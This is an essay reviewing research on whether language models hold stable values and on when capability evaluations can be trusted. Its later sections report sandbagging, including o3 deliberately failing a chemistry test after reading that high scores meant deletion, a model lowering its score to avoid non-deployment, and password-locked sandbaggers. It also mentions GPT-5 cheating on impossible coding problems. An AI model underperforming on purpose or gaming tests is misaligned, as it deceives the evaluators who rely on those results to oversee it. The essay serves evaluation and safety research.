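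In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of the 300 tests, when chance alone would produce about 5%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

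The second experiment repeated the utility fitting with 50 outcomes. The broad order held, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models still preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The order was least stable among outcomes of the same kind, such as saving lives in different regions. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

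Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes in each of the five contexts. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. The figure was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This number compares the two most extreme of five contexts, but the typical shift between any two was 1.55-fold. Ratios can also exaggerate a shift when they divide by the utility of an outcome that the model values about the same as "no change". If that utility moves from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio changes by a factor of three, although the model is nearly indifferent to the outcome both times.

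The 2.47 figure also doesn't mean that a model would trade 2.47 times as many lives in one context as in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility rises with the logarithm of a quantity, so going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. They calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another, which is different from dividing one utility by the other. Trhlik and colleagues' results still count against a single fixed exchange rate, because a model with fixed utilities would give the same ratio in every context, apart from noise.

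### A speechwriter with two clients

The shifts follow a pattern. Relative to their own averages, all five models leaned towards countries in the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North in the neutral context. Pairs of contexts that included Reddit produced 39% larger changes in rank than other pairs. So an evaluator who knew the context could predict something about the choices, which wouldn't be possible if the model chose at random.

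A defender of global values could therefore argue that the model's values stay fixed and only its task changes. A speechwriter will write things for one client that she would never write for another, without changing her own opinions. The vlog in particular required the model to speak as the presenter. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

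*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument more formally by separating how an agent values outcomes from how it values actions. The value it places on an action also depends on what it expects to happen next. In a game played over several rounds, for example, a player whose concern for money and fairness stays the same throughout might share money with a partner who will probably return the favour and keep it from one who won't.

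But anyone who says that a model has fixed values, as a speechwriter has her own opinions, should be able to say where they show. The neutral context may not reveal them, since Trhlik and colleagues found that it had its own formal, hedged style of reasoning and that its rankings were often further from the others than average. Answering the bare question "Which would you prefer?" may be just another job for the model. To defend the claim, someone would need to find behaviour that we could predict from fixed values but not from the description of the job.

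An alternative is to include the context in the description. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait as a score for behaviour on a stated range of inputs, and call it consistent if the score varies little. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over a conversation in some settings, but in others mirrored the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. A model that lies more after it has lied once is predictable, even though its honesty changes during the conversation.

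### A better generator that wins less often

Someone who prefers a kayak to a parrot should also prefer a better kayak to the same parrot. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned this idea into a test. They took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and expanded each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after checking that the order was clear.

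Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times each. The share of wins against one statement gives a curve with seven points, which should never fall as the versions improve. Here is the example they give of a curve that fails:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

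The fifth version is better than the fourth but wins slightly less often. With 20 trials, the smallest drop that could really occur is 0.05, so a single choice can make a curve fail. The researchers also measure how close each curve is to the nearest one that never falls. In this example, the nearest such curve replaces both 0.50 and 0.48 with 0.49. It accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the original curve, but the strict test still counts the original as a failure.

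Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Six models took the test both with and without time to reason:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

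Reasoning raised the score for every model except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Ministral-3B, a far smaller model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This contradicts the steady rise with size that Mazeika and colleagues reported, though Ajayi and colleagues tested few models from most families.

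A high score isn't always a sign of well-ordered values, because a flat curve also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Many of the comparisons may have been so one-sided for it that improving the ladder statement made no difference. Its choices would then be coherent, but those comparisons would hardly test the model. Reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from flatter curves. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have given it an advantage even though people and another model checked them.

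The models failed even though they could usually tell which version was better. When they compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. So a model may prefer the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to a parrot, and the parrot to the fifth. Mazeika and colleagues almost never found circular preferences like this in the largest models.

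The two results are compatible if a model orders very different options reliably but similar ones less so. In the same way, a cheap kitchen scale will always put a brick, a book and an envelope in the right order, but it may misorder three envelopes. Most of the 500 outcomes probably differed as much as a brick and a book, whereas neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together. The country and utility experiments by Trhlik and colleagues fit this explanation, since the large differences held across contexts and the small ones often didn't.

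Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on personal freedom and religion. They suggest that models reproduce real moral disagreement in their training data. That is plausible, but the test had only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

In most of these experiments, the model's choice had no consequences for it or anyone else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer. The utility functions they first fitted to seven models predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave each model a writing or translation task and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other used one it ranked low. Judges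 who couldn't see the outcome compared the results.

Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason. The models produced no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when offered nothing.

When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the models' work won 76.8% of the time, so they hadn't been doing their best without that encouragement. In this they differ from a conscientious translator, who might do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she merely tolerates because she always does her best. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, but they didn't simply ignore what the prompt said about funding. When the promised funding was for something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against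 work from a prompt with no sponsor.

Stated preferences may still affect some behaviour, despite Zhou and Ackerman's result. They describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A preference may therefore influence what a model recommends without influencing how much effort it puts into a task.

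Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and required them to begin the one they picked. In one experiment, the options were a short and a long version of the same task. Most models preferred the short version more strongly for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues, even when both kinds of task required outputs of the same length. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

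Wang and colleagues, like Mazeika and colleagues, found fewer circular preferences in more capable models. For questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and circular choices was −0.67. For professional tasks, the trend was weak and no longer statistically significant once they excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second option. They prefer the figures that include those models because they consider a choice that depends on position incoherent, whatever the cause. That is a fair description, but a model doesn't acquire values just by learning to stop favouring the first option.

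Choices with consequences may also be a better guide to later behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results. The estimated preferences described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found a weak correlation between the values implied by five small models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas and the values the models put first in longer answers. These models may have been bad at following the instruction to put their most important arguments first, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

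### Which global claims survive

The best-supported claim about values that hold across contexts is that models rank very different outcomes in a similar order in the contexts tested so far. This claim is also the least informative about any particular model, because nearly everyone would rank saving a life above receiving a small sum of money. An evaluator who knew only this about a model couldn't tell whether it wanted to help people or had only learned what people generally say they want.

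Some more distinctive tendencies also hold across contexts, as long as the claim is only about tendencies and not about a single ranking of everything. Every model that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid unwelcome truths, including in choices it had to act on. But when they gave the models tools and free time, the models did quite different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

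Emergent misalignment is evidence that behaviours on apparently unrelated tasks can share internal causes, so narrow training can alter many of them at once. A developer who fine-tunes a model on financial data should therefore retest its medical advice, even if nobody can say what the model's overall aims are.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that models have fixed exchange rates between lives, or that they will work towards whatever they rank highest. GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life describes its answers to a particular kind of question. It would be a poor basis for predicting how an agent built on GPT-4o would dispatch ambulances, which an evaluator would have to test directly.

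## Why describe a model piece by piece, and what does that leave out?

Suppose an evaluator tests how an agent built on GPT-4o dispatches ambulances, and it sends the nearest free one in 97 of 100 simulated emergencies. She has learned something about how the agent dispatches ambulances, but very little about what GPT-4o values. Several arguments, some better than others, support making only narrow claims like this.

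One reason to describe a model piece by piece is that a narrow claim can turn out to be false. For example, anyone with the same agent and simulator can test the claim that the agent sends the nearest ambulance by running another hundred emergencies. If it does so in only 60 of them, the claim is doubtful. The claim that the agent wants to save lives is much harder to refute, because when the agent sends a distant ambulance, a defender can suggest that it was keeping the near one for a worse emergency.

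But this argument counts against vague claims more than against global ones. The claim "The CoinRun agent wants to go right" covers every level of the game, and it would have been refuted if the agent had stopped at the permeable wall. A local claim can also become impossible to refute if its author adds a new condition after every failure.

People who disagree about aims can also agree on a local claim, as the two engineers did about their coding agent. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines someone who takes this attitude to an extreme. Asked about a model that earned high reward in training, this person says only, "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." This answer avoids reading too much into the model, but it would not help someone about to use the model for something new.

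Even "intention" can have a local meaning. Suppose a user tells a model that she is having a heart attack, and the model tells her to call an ambulance. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the model intended her to call one if it gives different advice, such as taking aspirin, once she says that an ambulance is on its way. Someone who thinks software can't intend anything can still accept this as a fact about the model's answers. In a related test of beliefs, the researchers warn that a model that answers questions consistently may not be consistent in other contexts.

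Interpretability findings have limits of the same kind. An intervention shows what a part of a network does on the inputs the researchers tried. Nobody has shown, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B uses its 28 addition neurons to schedule a meeting. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should be true where one would expect the system to get things right, fit with the system's other beliefs, guide its output, and occur across domains. A study of one set of sentences can't establish the last condition. This is a limit on the evidence so far, and it would matter less if researchers kept finding the same mechanism in new domains.

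### A mind without a goal slot

Another argument for describing a model piece by piece is that it may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an overall aim. According to Carlsmith, discussions of AI risk often picture a system as having a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues it. The engine includes the system's knowledge and ability to plan, and if training changes the goal, the same engine pursues the new one. Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. With *messy* goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by different situations, and the system's goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate.

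Carlsmith suspects people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task when someone describes it, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, though her instincts would be less reliable if she moved to cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks AI systems of roughly human ability will plausibly be messy to some extent too, because rules of thumb work quickly and well within a limited range of tasks. Demand for systems that can cope with new tasks is a reason to expect less messiness.

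If GPT-5 is messy, there may be no good answer to what it really wanted when it cheated on 92% of the impossible coding problems. Messy systems aren't necessarily safe, since people are messy too and some of them seek power very effectively.

Messiness also makes competence harder to separate from aims. In another of Carlsmith's examples, two people with similar intelligence and stamina apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves doing this kind of work efficiently. Bob would probably be worse at the job, however hard he tried, because he would handle the animals more gently and be distracted by horror.

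Bob is less competent on Harding and Sharadin's definition, since he is trying but does the job less well. A manager could measure how many cages he fills in an hour without knowing why he took the job. But she couldn't assume he would fill the same number if he stopped caring about animals, because his compassion affects both what he wants and what he can do. A measurement of a model's competence can therefore be accurate and still become outdated when a developer changes the model's values.

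### Honest in one place, dishonest in another

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question about people. In 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies in which they gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one way often didn't cheat in another. The average correlation between different tests of honesty was about 0.23, which means that a child's result on one test accounts for only about 5% of the variation in results on another.

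In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and much other research and found that measures of personality rarely correlated more than about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in behaviour. Many readers took him to mean that people have no consistent personalities, which he later denied.

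The philosopher John Doris used such findings to argue that most people lack *global traits*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that a global trait in Doris's sense requires both stability and consistency. *Stability* means behaving the same way whenever a similar situation comes up, and *consistency* means showing the trait across very different situations that call for it. A temperate person, for example, should show restraint every time she eats at a restaurant, and also when she drinks or eats alone at home. Doris accepted that people often have *local traits*, such as temperance when eating at home.

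Some of his evidence came from experiments on helping. In one from 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The situation clearly had a large effect. But each situation was tested on different people, so we can't tell from the figures whether those most likely to help when alone would also be the most likely to help in company. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a language model by giving the same model both situations, without it remembering one when it faces the other.

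Laboratory results may not hold outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, though, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The recordings can reasonably be summarized both as "someone will usually help" and as "most people won't help".

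The sceptics' claims are easy to exaggerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out that Doris, one of the sceptics, has repeatedly said that traits exist. Both sides now accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation, and they disagree about how best to describe the differences between people. Researchers who disagree about whether models have values could probably agree that a model's behaviour depends on both the model and its situation.

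### Averages and patterns

In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied that the correlations were low because psychologists were comparing single acts, which depend on all sorts of accidents. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) describes his finding that, for several kinds of behaviour, measurements became more reliable as he averaged over more occasions. A standard formula shows why. If two single tests have a correlation of r, and all the tests measure the same thing equally well, two averages of k tests each have a correlation of

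$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}.$$

Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 between single honesty tests rises to 0.60 for averages of five tests and 0.86 for averages of 20. So a child's average honesty could be quite predictable even though no single test predicted another well. Global traits later came to dominate personality psychology again, and people's scores on personality questionnaires have correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with their average behaviour.

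But an average is mainly useful for predicting another average. On the same assumptions, a child's average over 20 tests would correlate at only about 0.44 with her behaviour on one new test, and adding more tests to the average could not raise that above 0.48. This limit matters when a single act could do a lot of harm.

A person's average may also be stable only because she spends each week in much the same situations. Benchmark scores can mislead evaluators in the same way. A model that scores 80% every time it takes a benchmark is answering the same kinds of question each time, so its stable score doesn't show that it would do equally well on other kinds.

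Mischel responded by looking for a pattern in the variation. He and Yuichi Shoda, with others, studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each child reacted to particular events, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The children differed in how likely they were to become verbally aggressive when teased. The researchers described each child by a profile of *if-then* rules, which can stay the same even though the child's behaviour changes with the situation. Two children who are equally aggressive on average can have opposite profiles, one lashing out at other children and the other at adults.

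How well a profile predicts behaviour in new situations depends on how the observer describes the "if". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man reacts defensively when he perceives criticism, both at the bowling alley and at the office. An observer who noticed the criticism would have a single rule that she could also apply to a dinner party, whereas recording only the places would give her two separate facts about him.

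But to find that rule, she had to think about how the situation looked to him, and so about his beliefs and desires. The psychologist John Johnson complained that Mischel and Shoda's model mostly gave new names to the beliefs, desires and abilities that people already use to explain each other's behavior. If Johnson is right, if-then profiles that apply to new situations may not be much of an alternative to talking about what someone wants.

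### Attributing beliefs and desires together

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can work out a system's beliefs one at a time. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the shop shuts at five, when it shuts at six. The chatbot may believe that the shop shuts at five and want to help her, or it may believe that the shop shuts at six and want her to hurry. Each belief explains the answer only together with a particular desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that many philosophers define belief and desire together. On one such definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

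This view, known as *holism*, is a serious objection to describing a model's beliefs and desires piece by piece. It is a weaker objection to describing its behaviour that way, because "the chatbot gave the wrong closing time" doesn't attribute a belief or desire to the chatbot. Some descriptions of behaviour do, however. "The chatbot was dishonest about the closing time" assumes that the chatbot believed something other than what it said. Holism also doesn't imply that a system has one overall aim. A person's beliefs and desires may only make sense together, even if dozens of those desires conflict.

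Davidson and Daniel Dennett were also *interpretationists*. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, interpretationists such as Dennett add that treating the system as a rational agent must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

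On this view, a system can have an overall aim without having a goal slot. Even a messy system could have such an aim, as long as attributing it helped to predict what the system would do across many tasks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with language-model agents in 2023. The researchers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. A list of these conversations would not explain why they happened. Someone who knew the agent's goal could have predicted, halfway through, that it would invite the residents it hadn't yet met. This is good evidence that attributing a goal can be useful, but nobody had to infer the goal, because the researchers had written it into the agent's description.

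A language model on its own is a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider cases in which a model seems to use a new name to refer to something new. Such cases are hard to explain if the model only passes on meanings from human writing, as a photocopier does. They would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions, which interpretationism allows it to have without being conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which is a stricter test than prediction alone.

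A global description might also describe a character the model plays. Anthropic gives the example of a model continuing a story about David, whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants. If a model plays much the same assistant in most of its conversations, a good description of that assistant could predict its answers on untested subjects. The description would be useful whether the aims belonged to the model or only to the character.

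Interpretationists therefore have a good reply to someone who will only list local results. The list can't be used to predict what the agent will do on a task that isn't on it. Even a hundred simulated emergencies don't settle what the agent will do in the next one unless it resembles the others. Anyone who predicts from test results has to generalise, and the two sides disagree about how far to do so.

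### Two chatbots that are honest 90% of the time

Suppose a shop tries out two chatbots, A and B. Both know the right answers and answer honestly 90% of the time. A's rate is the same on every subject. B is never honest about refunds, which make up a tenth of the questions, and always honest about everything else.

An evaluator who asks each chatbot 100 randomly chosen questions will get about 90 honest answers from each, typically give or take three. Repeating the whole test with new questions won't help, because the two scores will vary by the same amount. But if she asks each question twice, in separate conversations, the difference is obvious:

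| Two answers to the same question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 81% | 90% |
| One honest, one dishonest | 18% | 0% |
| Both dishonest | 1% | 10% |

She now has two descriptions to choose from. One gives a 90% chance of honesty for every question. The other gives 99% for most questions and 1% for questions about refunds. She can score each by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the chatbot actually did, so that a perfect score is 0:

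| Description | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest 90% of the time" | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| "Honest except about refunds" | −0.84 | −0.01 |

The single average describes chatbot A better than the detailed profile does, but the profile is far better for chatbot B. Although the two chatbots are equally honest overall, a customer who wants a refund needs to know which one she is talking to.

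The evaluator should calculate these scores on questions that she didn't use to write the descriptions. Suppose she asks A ten questions on each of 50 subjects. By chance alone, A will probably give seven or fewer honest answers on three or four of the subjects. A profile that listed those subjects as A's weaknesses would fit her data better than the plain average, but it would predict A's answers to new questions less accurately. This is Epstein's point about single acts, and it shows that a more detailed profile isn't always more accurate.

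She also needs to hold back whole subjects. If her new questions cover only the same subjects as her original ones, B's profile will do very well, but she won't learn whether it would help with a subject she hasn't tested. Suppose all her questions about refunds came from customers who were entitled to a refund, and she has asked nothing about warranties. B may lie only about refunds, perhaps because it learned from transcripts in which staff did so. Or it may lie whenever the truth would cost the shop money. Both explanations fit everything she has seen, but only the second implies that B would lie to a customer with a valid warranty claim.

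If B lies about the warranty too, the evaluator has some reason to use the broader explanation, and she can test it again on compensation for late deliveries. If B is honest about the warranty, the narrower explanation fits better. The original list of results alone gave her no basis for predicting what B would say about warranties.

The two engineers could test their views of the coding agent in the same way. Before they give it a new kind of work, such as writing instructions for users, each should write down what they expect it to do. The engineer who thinks it wants to help might predict instructions that a beginner can follow. Her colleague, who thinks it wants to pass tests, has to decide how it would act when there are no tests. They should also compare their predictions with those of someone who ignores aims and assumes the agent will behave as it did on the most similar earlier task.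 If neither engineer predicts more accurately than that person, they have no reason yet to plan the agent's next job around what they think it wants.

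## When can a test of competence be trusted without knowing the model's aims?

Suppose the software company asks its two engineers whether their coding agent could also break into the payroll system. They build a copy of the system and tell the agent to get in, and it fails. The agent may lack the skill, its training may have made it reluctant to break into things, or it may have recognised the test and failed on purpose.

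A success would have been easier to interpret, because an agent that gets in has shown that it can, whether it wants to please the engineers or rob the company.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely an able agent is to hold back. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the agent has the ability, and let h be the probability that an agent with the ability would fail on purpose. If an able agent always succeeds when it tries, then after a failure

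$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{ph}{ph + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is able to do a task, and it fails the test. If an able agent would hold back 1% of the time, the failure lowers the probability that the agent is able to about 1%. If an able agent would hold back 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 17%, and if it would always hold back, the probability stays at 50%. A success raises the probability to 100%, whatever the agent's reasons for trying.

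Repeating the test doesn't help much. Twenty attempts would rule out bad luck, but an agent with a reason to deliberately underperform on one attempt has the same reason on the others.

Passing a test sometimes shows very little about the skill being tested. For example, an agent asked to break into a computer system might get in with a password that the engineers left in a file by mistake. Failing a test can also sometimes reveal an ability. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows none of the answers will get about 25 right by guessing, so someone who gets only five right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

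Neuropsychologists use tests of this kind to spot people who feign symptoms, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied them to language models. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks "B" scores about 25%, the same as random guessing.

### "It couldn't do it even if it tried"

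Failures on competence tests matter because developers use them to argue that their models are safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an *inability argument*, which is an argument that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments at the time.

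Evaluators don't need to know the model's aims, because they can assume the worst in their argument, for example that the model is scheming (hiding its real aims while working towards them).

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer has to establish. For the payroll system, the developer would have to show roughly the following. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has worked out how the agent or its users might break in. It has also designed easier substitute tasks that an agent would have to be able to do in order to break in. The agent fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, and that training reliably brings out whatever ability is there. The agent won't gain the ability while it is in use, and the red team is about as good at finding ways in as the agent and its users are.

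The evidence is still a series of failures, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that training reliably brings out the ability.

### Three ways to test, and what could spoil each

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argues that the assumptions an evaluator must make to trust a test depend on what the evaluator does to the model beforehand.

| What the evaluator does | What has to be absent |
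|---|---|
| Gives the model the test as it is | Gaming the test |
| First trains the model on the task by rewarding success | *Exploration hacking*: never producing the behaviour that would earn the reward |
| First trains the model on worked examples of the same kind as the test questions | *Gradient hacking*: interfering with how training changes the model |

A model tested as it is can give any answer, because nothing penalises a wrong one. Making the test more realistic only partly solves this, because a cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it sees very strong evidence otherwise.

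Training should stop the payroll agent from holding back if the evaluator rewards it each time it gets in, because holding back then earns it less reward. But training by reward can only strengthen something the agent does at least occasionally. If the agent never gets in, the evaluator has nothing to reward, and the agent's score stays at zero even if it has the skill.

Training a model on worked examples avoids this problem, because the evaluator supplies the successes. To resist, the model would have to shape its own thinking so that training failed to change it. Hubinger thought this would take detailed knowledge of how training affects the model, and that evaluators could probably trust this kind of test until models were well beyond human ability. He made an exception for a model that can edit its own weights or record commitments for itself in a database.

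The drawback is that somebody has to be able to write the examples. Evaluators often use rewards because they can recognise a success but can't produce one. As a compromise, Hubinger suggested training on examples of modest quality that people can write, then using rewards to see how much further the model can go.

Both kinds of training also make a test useless for finding out what the model tends to do. If an evaluator trains an agent to break into payroll systems and it succeeds, the evaluator learns that it can be taught to do so but not whether it would have chosen to without the training. Hubinger looked to a fourth kind of test to answer that question. It would rely on understanding what happens inside the model, but he couldn't say what assumptions it would need.

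### How high could the score go?

*Elicitation* is everything an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance, including prompting, tools and training. Each improvement in the score shows that the model can do at least that well. To argue that a model is unable to do something, an evaluator needs to show an upper limit on its performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound and says that more prompting, fine-tuning or different scaffolding could bring out more capability.

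Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what would make such a result an upper bound. The usual method is to prompt a *helpful-only* version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply even with harmful requests. This training should remove any reluctance that shows up across many tasks, because some of those tasks will come up in training. It is less likely to remove underperformance limited to a few important tests.

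Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself gives stronger evidence, but there may be too few such tasks for both training and testing. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on a task in the second group, such as secretly cooperating with another model, the training won't correct this, and a low score on that task will be weak evidence that the model can't do it.

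Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's aims. Training on human examples teaches the model human methods, which may not be the ones that work best for it. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent that learned to imitate those people might do worse than before. People also can't demonstrate performance beyond human ability. Redwood Research considers failures like these more worrying than gradient hacking.

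Scaffolding raises a different problem, because other people will keep improving it after the test. A developer can compare its red team with the attackers it has in mind. A team of a hundred full-time contractors probably has more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, but it doesn't have more than everyone on the internet who tinkers with AI. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as scaffolding improves, but one that has published the weights can't take them back.

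In practice, the commonest reason for a model not to try is a refusal, which is at least visible. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons. The level at which the company becomes concerned is 80%, the score for the answers that experts most often gave. Astra refused or sidestepped many of the questions, so its score depends on how the evaluator counts them:

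| How refusals count | Score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 63% |
| Left out | about 86% |
| As right answers | 90% |

OpenAI reports the highest and lowest of these figures. The middle one can be calculated from them if every extra success in the highest figure was a refusal, and it is consistent with how SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, treats refusals. Only the first figure is below the level of concern.

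OpenAI sensibly uses the highest figure as a cautious upper bound. On another test, about fixing errors in published laboratory methods, Astra scored 41% without the adjustment and 45% with it, both below the 54% level of concern, so refusals can't explain the low score. But the adjustment covers only refusals that OpenAI can detect, so a deliberately wrong answer would still count as an ordinary mistake.

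The company also ran a helpful-only version of Astra on some tests. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, both below the level of concern, 0.60. If safety training had been hiding an ability, the helpful-only version should have scored higher.

### Failing on purpose

There is good evidence that models can sandbag, but much of it comes from experiments that pushed them to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, describes an early study in which researchers instructed a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model complied, which shows that it had the competence to underperform selectively, but the aim came from the researchers.

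In another study from the review, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and added that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Nobody told it to underperform, but it scored lower than it did without the warning and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to do worse.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that a high score would lead to deletion. The model worked out all the right answers and then answered badly enough to fail, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The case shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but not how often models do so when there is no such note.

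A good experiment has to distinguish a model that underperforms on purpose from one that lacks the ability. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) does this by giving a model the same harmless tasks twice, once plain and once labelled as a test of dangerous capabilities. The model's instructions give it the goal of helping as many users as possible, warn that a high score on such tests would lead to changes that prevent this, and tell it to underperform covertly. Since the tasks are identical, a lower score under the label can't come from a lack of ability. A developer could run the same comparison without the instructions to see whether the label alone changes the score.

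Spotting a sandbagging model is harder when the evaluator doesn't know what triggers the sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the ability. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

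After 160 hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it got two right.

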